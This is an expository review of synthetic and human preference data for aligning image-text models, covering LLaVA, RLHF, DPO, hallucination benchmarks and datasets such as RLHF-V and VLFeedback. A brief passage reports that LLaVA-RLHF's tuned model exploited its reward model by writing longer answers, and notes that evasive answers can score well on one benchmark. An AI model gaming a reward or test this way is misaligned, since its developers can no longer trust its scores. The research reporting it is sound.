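# Synthetic preference data for aligning image-text models, compared with text-only preference tuning

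## Image-text models, preference pairs and how models are trained on them

An image-text model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph and ask how many people are in it, or a scanned invoice and ask for the total. Researchers call these models vision-language models (VLMs), large vision-language models (LVLMs) or multimodal large language models (MLLMs), and the names are nearly interchangeable.

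Developers train these models in stages. Preference tuning, one of the last, uses pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer marked as better, and makes answers like the better one more probable. People can write and mark the pairs, but that is slow and costs money, so developers of text-only language models often use other models instead. Pairs made this way are called synthetic preference data. The practice is newer for image-text models, and *Synth-Align* (Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung, 2024) still called it underexplored. Whether a method that works for text also works for images depends a good deal on how an image-text model works inside and how preference tuning changes it.

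### Encoder, connector, language model

*A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes the three parts that most image-text models have. A vision encoder compresses the image into a set of vectors (lists of numbers). A connector converts those vectors into a form the language model can take as input. The language model, already trained on a great deal of text, then generates the answer.

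The design is easiest to follow in LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built from existing parts. Their encoder comes from CLIP, a model whose training placed images and matching captions close together in one vector space. Their language model is Vicuna, an open chatbot. The connector is a single matrix $W$. If $Z_v$ stands for the encoder's output, the connector computes

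$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v ,$$

and each vector in $H_v$ has the same length as the vectors that represent words inside Vicuna. The image therefore enters the language model as a run of extra tokens beside the tokens of the question (a token is a word or part of a word). From there on the model does what a text-only model does. It generates the answer one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the image, the question and the tokens before it.

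Liu and colleagues trained this model in two steps. They first trained only $W$ on 595,000 image-caption pairs, to fit the image vectors to the frozen language model. Then they trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images, with the encoder still frozen. GPT-4 had generated those examples from human captions and lists of objects with their coordinates, without access to the images. The original LLaVA therefore already used synthetic data, but as examples to imitate rather than as preferences.

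Other models use more elaborate connectors. Some use a small network to extract a fixed number of vectors from the image, and others insert new layers into the language model. LLaVA's basic design is still in use, however. *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?* (2025) follows it with a newer encoder and a newer language model, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents LLaVA as the minimal template. Much of the research on preference data for images uses LLaVA models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, which are small by present standards.

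### Answers that text alone makes likely

The three parts differ greatly in size. In Qwen-VL, another model from 2023, Yin and colleagues put the language model at about 80% of the parameters, the encoder at about 20% and the connector at under 1%. The amounts of training data are even more uneven. Vicuna was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text by their count, while LLaVA's two image stages used roughly 750,000 examples in total.

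A model like this has already learned strong statistical expectations about which words follow which before it is given its first image. These expectations, which are based on text alone and don't depend on what the image shows, are its language prior. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, names the separate pretraining of the language model as a particular reason why image-text models favour memorised or textual context over the picture.

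A visual hallucination is a statement in a model's answer that the image does not support. For example, if a photo shows a table with two cups on it and the question is "What is on the table?", a correct answer is "two cups". A model may well answer "two cups and a spoon", because descriptions of tables with cups often also mention spoons.

Errors of this type are common enough that Li, Du and colleagues (2023) could count them in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. The researchers had four early models describe photographs and listed the objects that the models invented. In photos that contained a dining table, between 56% and 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables in the dataset. Li and colleagues attribute the errors more to the image-based instruction data, in which a few common objects dominate, than to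 the text pretraining. Their counts cannot really separate the two causes, since tables and cutlery appear together in both kinds of data.

The question can cause the same kind of error. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) show a photo of a parked motorcycle with nobody on it and ask for the gender of the person riding it. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with additional training answered that he was a man.

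The language prior is hard to train away because it is often right. Liu and colleagues tested a text-only GPT-4 on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and it correctly answered about 71% of the questions that come with an image. They note that some of those questions do not need the image. Not every visual hallucination comes from the prior, however. LLaVA affirmed that a fridge contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt when it contained yogurt and, separately, strawberries. Liu and colleagues attribute this error to the model treating the image as a "bag of patches", which is a failure of perception that correcting the language prior would not fix.

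### Preference pairs and reward models

Imitation training gives a model only answers to copy, so the model never sees an answer like "two cups and a spoon" marked as wrong. Sun and colleagues tried to do without such examples by scoring LLaVA's training data with a learned judge, removing 30%, 50% or 70% of it, and retraining. Hallucination scores barely changed. They suspected this was because the training lacked negative feedback, though they also allowed that their judge may have been too weak.

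A preference pair supplies the negative example. It consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ ($w$ for "win", $l$ for "lose"). For an image-text model, the prompt consists of an image and a question. In the example, $x$ is the photo together with "What is on the table?", $y_w$ is "two cups" and $y_l$ is "two cups and a spoon".

The older way of using such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number $r(x, y)$. Pairs contain no numbers, only a winner and a loser, so the method needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

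$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w) + \exp r(x,y_l)} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If "two cups" has a reward of 1.5 and "two cups and a spoon" has a reward of 0.5, the formula gives a probability of $\sigma(1)$, about 73%, that a judge picks "two cups". Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the judges' actual choices by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs.

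The next stage tunes the image-text model to produce answers with high reward. Left alone, the tuning would drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so the objective subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

In this expression, $\pi$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of $\pi$ from before this training. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

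Sun and colleagues used this procedure to make LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first image-text model trained with RLHF. They sampled pairs of answers from their own model and paid crowdworkers about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons. The workers had to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither contained any. The reward model, a copy of the image-text model with a numerical output, received the image along with the question and the answer.

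The reward model was easy to exploit. Because it came from the same flawed model, it missed many hallucinations, and the tuned model earned reward by writing longer answers. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the score on a general helpfulness test rose from 86.3 to 93.4, while the score on a hallucination test stayed at 1.8. Sun and colleagues then gave the reward model human-written captions of the image to check answers against, and added penalties for length and for wrong answers to questions with a known solution. The hallucination score rose to 2.1, a modest gain on a test of 96 questions. Still, unlike a judge of text, a judge of answers about images has to perceive the image at least as well as the model it judges, or get the facts from another source.

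### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning loop that samples answers all through training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective as RLHF, reward minus penalty, and uses the fact that its best solution has a known form:

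$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

In words, the ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and makes the probabilities add up to one. It is far too expensive to compute in practice. But anyone can turn the equation round and solve it for the reward:

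$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and of the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

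In the two-cups example, the model and its reference are identical before training, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of "two cups" by 2 relative to the reference, making that answer about 7 times as likely, and lowers that of "two cups and a spoon" by 4, making it about 55 times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-4)) = 0.6$, and the loss drops to $-\log \sigma(0.6) = 0.437$.

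The size of each update depends on how badly the model still ranks the pair. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient is weighted by $\sigma$ of the negative margin. In the example, this weight shrinks from 0.5 at the start to about 0.35. It is above 0.5 for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. They found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the log-probability of "two cups" had fallen by 1 and that of "two cups and a spoon" by 7, the loss would still be 0.437, so the loss can fall even when the good answer becomes less likely. Both answers are also conditioned on the same image, so a model could lower the loss on this pair by mentioning spoons less often in every answer, regardless of what the photo shows. The later method mDPO targets this weakness.

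The tests in the original DPO paper covered only text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. By 2024, Amirloo and colleagues called DPO the most widely used objective for aligning image-text models, and it seems to have spread largely because it is much simpler to run. DPO has no reward model to score new answers, so everything the model learns about good and bad answers has to come from the preference pairs.

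### Where the pairs come from

A pair for an image-text model has four ingredients, and a machine can supply any of them.

| Ingredient | From people | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A photograph of a table with two cups | An image generator draws the table from a written description |
| Prompt | Someone types "What is on the table?" | A language model writes the question from a caption |
| Answers | Someone writes "two cups", or strikes the spoon from a model's answer | One or more models answer, or a model adds a spoon to a correct answer |
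| Judgement | An annotator picks the better answer | A stronger model, a reward model or the tuned model itself picks, or a program checks the answer against a known one |

Papers tend to classify datasets only by the last row, who did the judging. Amirloo and colleagues list the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons as human data because people judged them, although GPT-4 generated the prompts and a model wrote both answers. Synth-Align uses machines for all four ingredients. Text-only data has no image row, and its judge can read everything the tuned model reads. With image-text data, the judge may see the image itself, a caption of it, or only the answers.

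Preference pairs can be ordered without a separate judging step. Amirloo and colleagues distinguish ranking, where a judge orders finished answers, from construction, where the way a pair is made determines its order. For example, if a program changes "two cups" to "two cups and a spoon", the changed answer is the worse one, provided that the original was right and the photo contains no spoon.

The source of the answers also matters. On-policy data consists of answers sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data comes from anywhere else, such as another model, a person, or an edit to an existing answer. If the model being trained produced the spoon, DPO makes a mistake that the model actually makes less likely. If another model produced it, DPO may train against an error that this model would rarely make.

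Rafailov and colleagues assumed that both answers in a pair come from the reference model. Where they do not, they recommended a round of imitation training on the chosen answers to narrow the mismatch. Most public preference datasets for images are off-policy for anyone who downloads them. Amirloo and colleagues point out that even on-policy pairs become outdated as the model changes during training. Online methods avoid this by sampling and judging new answers during training. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses "offline" for methods whose data is complete before training begins.

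### Benchmarks for hallucination

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) is one of five tests that recur in this research. It compares the objects a model mentions when describing an image with a list of the objects actually there. It measures both the share of captions that contain at least one invented object and the share of all mentioned objects that are invented. If a caption names a table, cups and a spoon but the image has no spoon, it counts as one caption with a hallucination, and one of its three objects counts as invented.

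*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines free description with yes/no questions about whether objects exist, what they are like and how they relate to each other. It is designed to run without a language model as judge. For the descriptions, *Attention Reallocation* (2025) lists four scores over 1,004 samples, including a version of CHAIR and a coverage score. The coverage score shows whether a model avoids errors merely by mentioning less.

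POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), from Li and colleagues, consists only of yes-or-no questions about objects, such as "Is there a spoon in the image?" The correct answer is yes for half of them. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, because they are common, or because they usually appear alongside objects in the picture. The last setting is the hardest. The original test used 500 images per setting, with six questions about each image. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the larger version now in use, which has 27,000 questions across three image collections. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) shows that researchers still rely on the test. The main score is F1, and low values need careful interpretation because a model that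 answers yes to every question gets 66.7.

In the other two tests, a language model grades the answers. MMHal-Bench, by Sun and colleagues, has 96 image-question pairs of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and questions about objects that are not in the image. GPT-4 checks each answer for hallucination by comparing it with a human-written one. LLaVA-Bench measures general helpfulness and has two versions, one with 90 questions on 30 ordinary photos and one with 60 questions on 24 more varied images. A text-only GPT-4 reads a description of each image and rates both the model's answer and a reference answer that GPT-4 wrote from the same description. The score is the model's rating as a percentage of the reference answer's rating. Sun and colleagues advise using both tests, because short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench.

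## How large the gap is, and why it arose

Researchers have called preference data for images scarce or underexplored for about two years, but they have meant different things. In July 2024, Amirloo and colleagues called the effect of preference alignment on image-text models "comparatively underexplored". Their main concern, more than missing data, was that each new paper brought its own dataset and often its own base model and training method, which made it hard to tell which of these had helped. Wijaya and colleagues made a narrower claim in their December 2024 paper, Synth-Align. Its November 2025 revision still describes the use of synthetic data for alignment as under explored, "particularly in multimodal settings".

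The latest version of the claim is about availability. In *AMALIA-VL*, Glória-Silva, Cardeira and colleagues (2026) present an image-text model for European Portuguese. They say they made their own preference data because public multimodal preference datasets were lacking. But they also took 100,000 examples from the preference data of InternVL3.5, another open image-text model, after removing those with restrictive licences, so public data did exist in June 2026. They seem to have lacked enough data that they could freely re-release, and any data in European Portuguese.

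### Counting the datasets

UltraFeedback, a text-only preference dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues released in 2023, contains about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 judged the answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled 40 million preference pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of text-only reward models from 2025, and trained the models on 26 million of them.

*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 public datasets for image-text models. The table below shows some of them, with details from Amirloo and colleagues and from *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), and adds POVID and Synth-Align. GPT-4V is the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and COCO is a widely used collection of everyday photographs.

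| Dataset | Year | Size | Images | Judge | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | | | | | |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | 64,000 prompts | None | GPT-4 | General answer quality |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2025 | 40 million pairs | None | People and language models | General reward models |
| **Image-text** | | | | | |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 2023 | 10,000 pairs | COCO | People | Hallucination |
| RLHF-V | 2023 | 1,400 pairs, later 5,700 | UniMM-Chat, later more varied | People, by correction | Hallucination |
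| VLFeedback | 2023 | 82,400 prompts, 399,400 pairs | 67,000 from many datasets | GPT-4V | Helpfulness, faithfulness to the image, ethics |
| POVID | 2024 | 17,000 pairs | COCO | GPT-4V, by planting errors | Hallucination |
| CLIP-DPO | 2024 | 750,000 | 12 datasets | CLIP | Hallucination |
| RLAIF-V | 2024 | 83,000 | 7 datasets | Two models | Hallucination |
| MMPR | 2024 | 3.25 million | Not listed | Automated pipeline | Reasoning |
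| Synth-Align | 2024 | 9,000 | Generated | Reward models | Hallucination, general trustworthiness |
| MM-RLHF | 2025 | 120,000 | 7 datasets and new material | People | Hallucination, maths, video, safety, conversation |

The size of the gap depends heavily on which rows one compares. VLFeedback has more prompts than UltraFeedback, and its first version appeared in the same year. But the Skywork collection is about 12 times the size of MMPR and more than 50 times the size of CLIP-DPO, the next largest image-text set. Two text datasets can't establish a trend, but they are consistent with image data starting only slightly behind and text data then growing much faster. Human-judged image data is the smallest category. As of March 2025, Yu and colleagues knew of no public, fully human-annotated multimodal dataset with more than 200,000 samples.

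MMPR is more than twice as large as the other 18 datasets in the survey combined, so the column's total mostly reflects one automated pipeline for reasoning problems.

Such a count leaves out a lot. The units differ, since VLFeedback has either 82,400 or 399,400 examples depending on whether one counts prompts or pairs. The datasets also overlap. Of the five that Amirloo and colleagues reviewed, three use COCO photographs and take their prompts from LLaVA's training data, so adding their sizes together overstates how much variety a model would see. A list of public datasets also omits companies' private data. According to the survey, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL went through a DPO stage with both image-text and text-only preference data, but that data isn't among the 19.

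Even the column for aims needs to be read with some care. Yu and colleagues list VLFeedback under hallucination, but GPT-4V also rated its answers for helpfulness and ethical problems.

### The first human-labelled datasets

A bigger dataset is not necessarily a more useful one either, and the two oldest image-text sets in the table are a good illustration.

The reward model behind LLaVA-RLHF missed many hallucinations, so Sun and colleagues gave it captions to check answers against. In text-only work, developers had dealt with the same problem by collecting fresh comparisons as the model changed. Sun and colleagues decided against this partly because of the cost, and partly because they saw no guarantee that more comparisons would make the reward model much better at judging images.

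The extra facts were five human-written captions for each COCO photograph and, for some multiple-choice questions, three written explanations of the correct answer. The reward model was given these facts both while it was trained on the comparisons and while it scored new answers. This method requires images that someone has already described, so COCO's captions are another reason to keep using it.

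Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, started from a different complaint. Suppose one long answer misreads a clock and another miscounts the people in the room. Annotators will often disagree about which is better, and even when they agree, the pair may not contain the correct time. Yu and colleagues split the difference $Y$ between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

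$Y_p$ is the behaviour that people actually prefer, such as getting the clock right. $Y_s$ is a superficial pattern that happens to be more common in the chosen answers, such as a particular word, and a model that learns it will earn reward without behaving better. $Y_n$ is random variation in wording, which doesn't mislead the model but makes it need more examples. When annotators rank two separately written answers, their rankings mix all three parts together.

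The RLHF-V annotators therefore corrected answers instead of ranking them. They took 1,400 answers from an image-text model called Muffin and rewrote only the wrong parts. The original became the rejected answer and the corrected version became the chosen one. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and between two and three corrections. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

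Ordinary DPO would give a corrected word no more weight than any other word. Yu and colleagues changed the way it scores an answer:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

Here $y_u$ contains the unchanged tokens and $y_c$ the corrected ones. The factor $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and $N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$ keeps long answers from scoring higher just because they are long. In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and 4 corrected ones, the corrections would carry about 6% of the weight if all tokens counted equally, and 25% if $\gamma$ were 5.

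RLHF-V's headline result, a 34.8% reduction in hallucination from only 1,400 examples, refers to errors about objects. Human annotators checked 146 answers from each model and found such errors in 33.6% of Muffin's answers and 21.9% of RLHF-V's. The share of answers with any kind of hallucination fell by about a quarter, from 74.7% for Muffin to 55.5% for RLHF-V. It was 72.6% for LLaVA-RLHF, which used seven times as many preference examples.

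This is decent evidence that corrections are an efficient kind of data, but it doesn't show that 1,400 corrections beat 10,000 rankings. The two models had different starting points. Yu and colleagues also trained RLHF-V on VQAv2, a large set of human-labelled questions about images, and stopped cropping training images at random, and they report that both changes helped. On MMHal-Bench, annotators found hallucinations in 52.1% of answers from both RLHF-V and LLaVA 1.5, which had no preference tuning.

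### Judges, images and cost

One common explanation for why so few datasets followed is that models able to judge answers about images arrived late. In 2023, a developer of text data could ask GPT-4 to compare answers, while Yu and colleagues left collecting preferences from image-text models for when those models became more capable. They had good reason to be cautious, since their annotators found hallucinations in 45.9% of the answers from GPT-4V, the best model in their comparison.

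The first version of VLFeedback, which used GPT-4V as its judge, appeared in 2023. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4V's choices with those of human annotators on 200 pairs and found 76% agreement, the same rate as between the humans themselves. The test was small and asked about overall quality, so it is only weak evidence that GPT-4V could reliably spot hallucinations. A judge that shares the blind spots of the model it judges may also reinforce that model's errors, as *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and agreement rates can hide this risk. Still, developers had a usable judge by the end of 2023, so its late arrival can explain why synthetic preference data for image-text models got off to a slow start, but not why there is a shortage in 2026.

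Images are a more lasting difficulty. Anyone can write a text prompt from scratch, but a question about an invoice requires an image of one. The 82,400 prompts in VLFeedback came with 67,000 different images. Ordinary photographs are easy to find, so the main difficulty is finding specialised images and getting the right to reuse them. Yu and colleagues say that existing preference datasets cover text recognition, mathematical problems and charts poorly. Glória-Silva and colleagues had to work from public-domain image collections and render their own images of text and infographics. This difficulty accounts for the narrow range of the data better than for its quantity, because one image can support several questions, and each question yields six pairs of answers if four models reply.

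Labelling cost is probably the most frequently cited reason for the gap, but it is a weak explanation for synthetic data. Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-4V's judgements cost $0.004 per sample, compared with $0.50 for the human judgements in LLaVA-RLHF. The human figure looks too high, because Sun and colleagues report a cost of $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons, or $0.30 each. Li and colleagues also write that their method costs about 1/45 as much as human annotation, but the ratio would be 1/125 using their own human figure and 1/75 using the one from Sun and colleagues.

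Cost is a reasonable explanation for why human-corrected datasets are small, but it can't explain much about the size of synthetic ones. At $0.004 each, judging all 82,400 samples would cost about $330. Human comparisons for the same number of prompts would cost roughly $25,000 at the LLaVA-RLHF rate, which is a serious expense for a university group but a trivial one for a large AI company. These sums leave out the cost of generating the answers, and careful correction of the RLHF-V kind presumably costs more than a quick comparison.

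### A narrow aim and unreliable tests

Yu and colleagues surveyed 19 datasets, and for nine of them the only listed aim is reducing hallucination. They describe this as the original purpose of alignment methods for image-text models. The focus made sense because invented objects were a glaring fault that annotators could check for by looking at the picture. But data with a single aim may do little to improve a model's other abilities, or may even harm them.

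Li and colleagues tested several aligned models on other tasks and found some signs of this. LLaVA-RLHF scored higher than its starting model on MMHal-Bench but lower on two other tests. Its score fell from 1,316 to 1,203 on the perception part of MME, a broad test of image understanding, and from 33.1 to 30.6 on MMMU, a set of academic questions with images. POVID also improved on MMHal-Bench and did worse on the other two tests. The training methods may have contributed to these losses as much as the data did, and Li and colleagues were promoting a broader dataset of their own. Even so, a developer who saw these results would have had little reason to add such data to a general-purpose model.

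The reliability of the hallucination tests was also in doubt. Sun and colleagues reported that MMHal-Bench agreed well with human judgement. A few months later, Yu and colleagues tried it and concluded that GPT-4 couldn't reliably detect hallucinations with it, because the written descriptions of the images were incomplete. GPT-4 is given only those descriptions, so it may mark a correct detail as invented if nobody wrote it down, and it can't check a false one against the image. Yu and colleagues kept GPT-4's ratings of how informative the answers were and relied on human annotators for the rest. Later papers, including Synth-Align, still reported MMHal-Bench hallucination scores.

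Poor measurement plausibly slowed the field down, because it is hard to justify building a dataset ten times as large if nobody can tell whether the smaller one helped. The evidence is only circumstantial, however, and researchers kept producing datasets despite the bad tests. Amirloo and colleagues complained in 2024 that it was still unclear which of these datasets worked.

### Borrowed alignment and verifiable rewards

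The language model inside an image-text model has often already gone through preference tuning, so developers may feel that they can skip the step for images. Yu and colleagues found that most leading multimodal models, including Qwen2-VL, Molmo and Pixtral, stopped after instruction tuning. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it, since developers might equally have stopped there for lack of good data.

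AMALIA-VL is a clearer case of borrowing. Glória-Silva and colleagues built it on a language model already tuned with DPO and reused that model's safety data, but they still ran a preference stage with about 300,000 examples, including new safety data made from images. Alignment from text seems to reduce the need for image preference data without removing it.

The most recent explanation for the gap is that researchers turned to verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer against a known correct one and so need no preference pairs. After the text-only reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025, a series of projects applied its approach to images and video. Yu and colleagues counted about ten by March. One of them, MMR1-Math, reached top-tier results with only 6,000 examples, and another, LMM-R1, improved on image-based maths after training on text alone. If a few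 thousand problems with answer keys can produce such results, creating millions of preference pairs seems less worthwhile, at least for maths.

This may well be part of why the shortage has lasted, but it can't have caused it, because Amirloo and colleagues had already described the field as underexplored half a year before DeepSeek-R1 came out. A rule that checks final answers is also little help when the task is to describe a photograph, because there is no single correct description to compare against.

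The timing of capable judges' arrival and the supply of suitable images seem to explain the early gap best. Demand probably better explains why the gap persisted. Developers could build on language models that were already aligned, the datasets were narrow and had mixed results, and from 2025 there was an alternative that worked well for reasoning.

### Crowded and thin aims

By 2026, the shortage was mostly a lack of datasets for particular purposes. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, sort preference datasets by purpose. They name six for hallucination and two for safety (SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V). They name none for agents, meaning models that operate websites or other software by looking at the screen, and list only general sources of feedback, such as human demonstrations and rewards from the environment. They note that much of the work on agents concerns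 text-only tool use or benchmarks for operating interfaces.

The amount of preference data for reasoning is no longer small. Reasoning has by far the largest dataset, MMPR, and several smaller ones for maths and verifiable rewards. But in the 2025 survey by Yu and colleagues, none of the 19 datasets has documents, charts or text recognition as its listed aim, and only one is specifically about comparing several images. MM-RLHF is broader than most, with video and safety data judged by people, but its 120,000 examples are spread across five aims.

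Most datasets also record only which answer was preferred. *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* warns that a single score can hide whether the losing answer invented an object, misread a chart or proposed an impossible action on a screen. A model trained on such a pair can learn that one answer is better without learning which part of the image made it so. RLHF-V's corrections preserve that information, but people had to write them.

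Preference data is also scarce in languages other than English, as are reliable models for scoring answers. Glória-Silva and colleagues found that open reward models scored answers in European Portuguese inconsistently, so they used a general-purpose model instead.

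## Ranking by a stronger model: from UltraFeedback to VLFeedback

A developer without a reliable reward model can use a stronger general-purpose model to rank the answers. This worked for text before anyone tried it at scale on images, and the design of the image version is based mostly on the text one.

### Scores from GPT-4, pairs for DPO

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took its prompts from six public datasets and, for each prompt, drew four models at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B and included several sizes of the same model family. Cui and colleagues wanted good and bad answers to come in similar styles, because a reward model might otherwise learn to recognise the strong models' style instead of good answers.

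GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given all four answers to a prompt together, with a description of what each score means, and had to give a reason for each score. Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 read each answer separately and give it a single overall score. Reward models trained on the two kinds of score did about equally well on three sets of human comparisons. On a fourth set, which neither had trained on, the model trained with separate criteria predicted 65.2% of human choices and the other 62.0%. Separate criteria may be more precise, or reading the answers side by side may help, but the experiment can't show which because it changed both at once.

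Cui and colleagues used their reward model to tune a 13-billion-parameter chat model with reinforcement learning. The chat model's average win rate against older OpenAI models rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, as judged by GPT-4. On a subset of the comparisons, human annotators gave the tuned model a similar average win rate (64.3%, against 67.3% from GPT-4), but they and GPT-4 sometimes disagreed widely. On one of the three question sets, the model won 61% of the time according to GPT-4 and 46% according to the humans.

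DPO needs pairs of answers, but UltraFeedback provides scores for individual answers. To make pairs for *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) averaged each answer's scores, took the answer with the highest average as the chosen one, and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Always rejecting the worst answer would have produced easier and less varied pairs.

Tunstall and colleagues first trained Mistral 7B, an open language model, to imitate about 200,000 synthetic dialogues, and then ran DPO on the pairs. The resulting model, Zephyr-7B, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation that GPT-4 marks out of 10. Llama2-Chat-70B, which is ten times larger and was trained with a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and models trained on its own output, which may explain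 part of Zephyr's lead over Llama. Zephyr was much weaker than the leading commercial models in maths and coding.

Their comparison of training methods is more informative. After one round of imitation, the model scored 6.64. From there, a second round of imitation on the best UltraFeedback answers lowered the score to 6.19, while DPO on the same dataset raised it to 7.00. The rejected answers therefore seem to have mattered, even though none of them came from the model being trained.

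*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open language models, updates the recipe with newer answering models and GPT-4o as the judge. It also adds on-policy data. For some prompts, one answer came from the model about to undergo DPO and the rest came from other models. Including such pairs gave better average results than using other models' answers alone. But only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs (about 7%) in the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model were labelled as on-policy.

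This mix beat UltraFeedback by an average of 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. The developers suspect that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than it. They also found that the number of different prompts mattered more than the number of pairs. Making 383,000 pairs instead of 64,000 from the same UltraFeedback answers produced no overall improvement. The choice of judge also made little difference, with average scores ranging from 56.6 to 57.3 across five judges. I expect a wider spread with images, since judges can differ in how well they interpret images as well as text.

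### Captions as a substitute for the image

A text-only GPT-4 can't judge an answer about a photo it can't see, but one workaround is to give it a caption. GPT-4 had already generated LLaVA's training examples from captions, and it can give feedback from them too. DRESS (Chen, Sikka and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to write feedback in ordinary language, as Li and colleagues note in their VLFeedback paper. Video researchers have used captions in place of the frames.

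The approach is cheap and lets developers reuse a good text judge, but it has the same weakness as the grading in MMHal-Bench, which also relies on written descriptions. Suppose the caption of the two-cups photo is "a wooden table with two cups". The judge can't tell whether there was no spoon or the captioner didn't mention one. If it treats the caption as complete, it will correctly reject "two cups and a spoon", but it would also reject that answer if the photo did contain a spoon.

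A vaguer caption, such as "a table set for coffee", is worse because it omits the number of cups and makes a spoon seem likely. The judge then has to rely on the same kind of language prior that caused the hallucination. Longer captions omit less, but if a model writes them, they can contain their own hallucinations, and the judge would then reward answers that repeat them.

### VLFeedback and Silkie

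VLFeedback avoids the problem by giving the image to the judge. Li and colleagues took its prompts from existing datasets that cover everyday photos, documents, medical images and attempts to elicit harmful answers. They collected answers to each prompt from at least four models, drawn from a pool of 12 that included GPT-4V, Qwen-VL-Chat and several versions of LLaVA. GPT-4V then received the image, the question and the answers, and rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the answer is consistent with the image) and ethical considerations.

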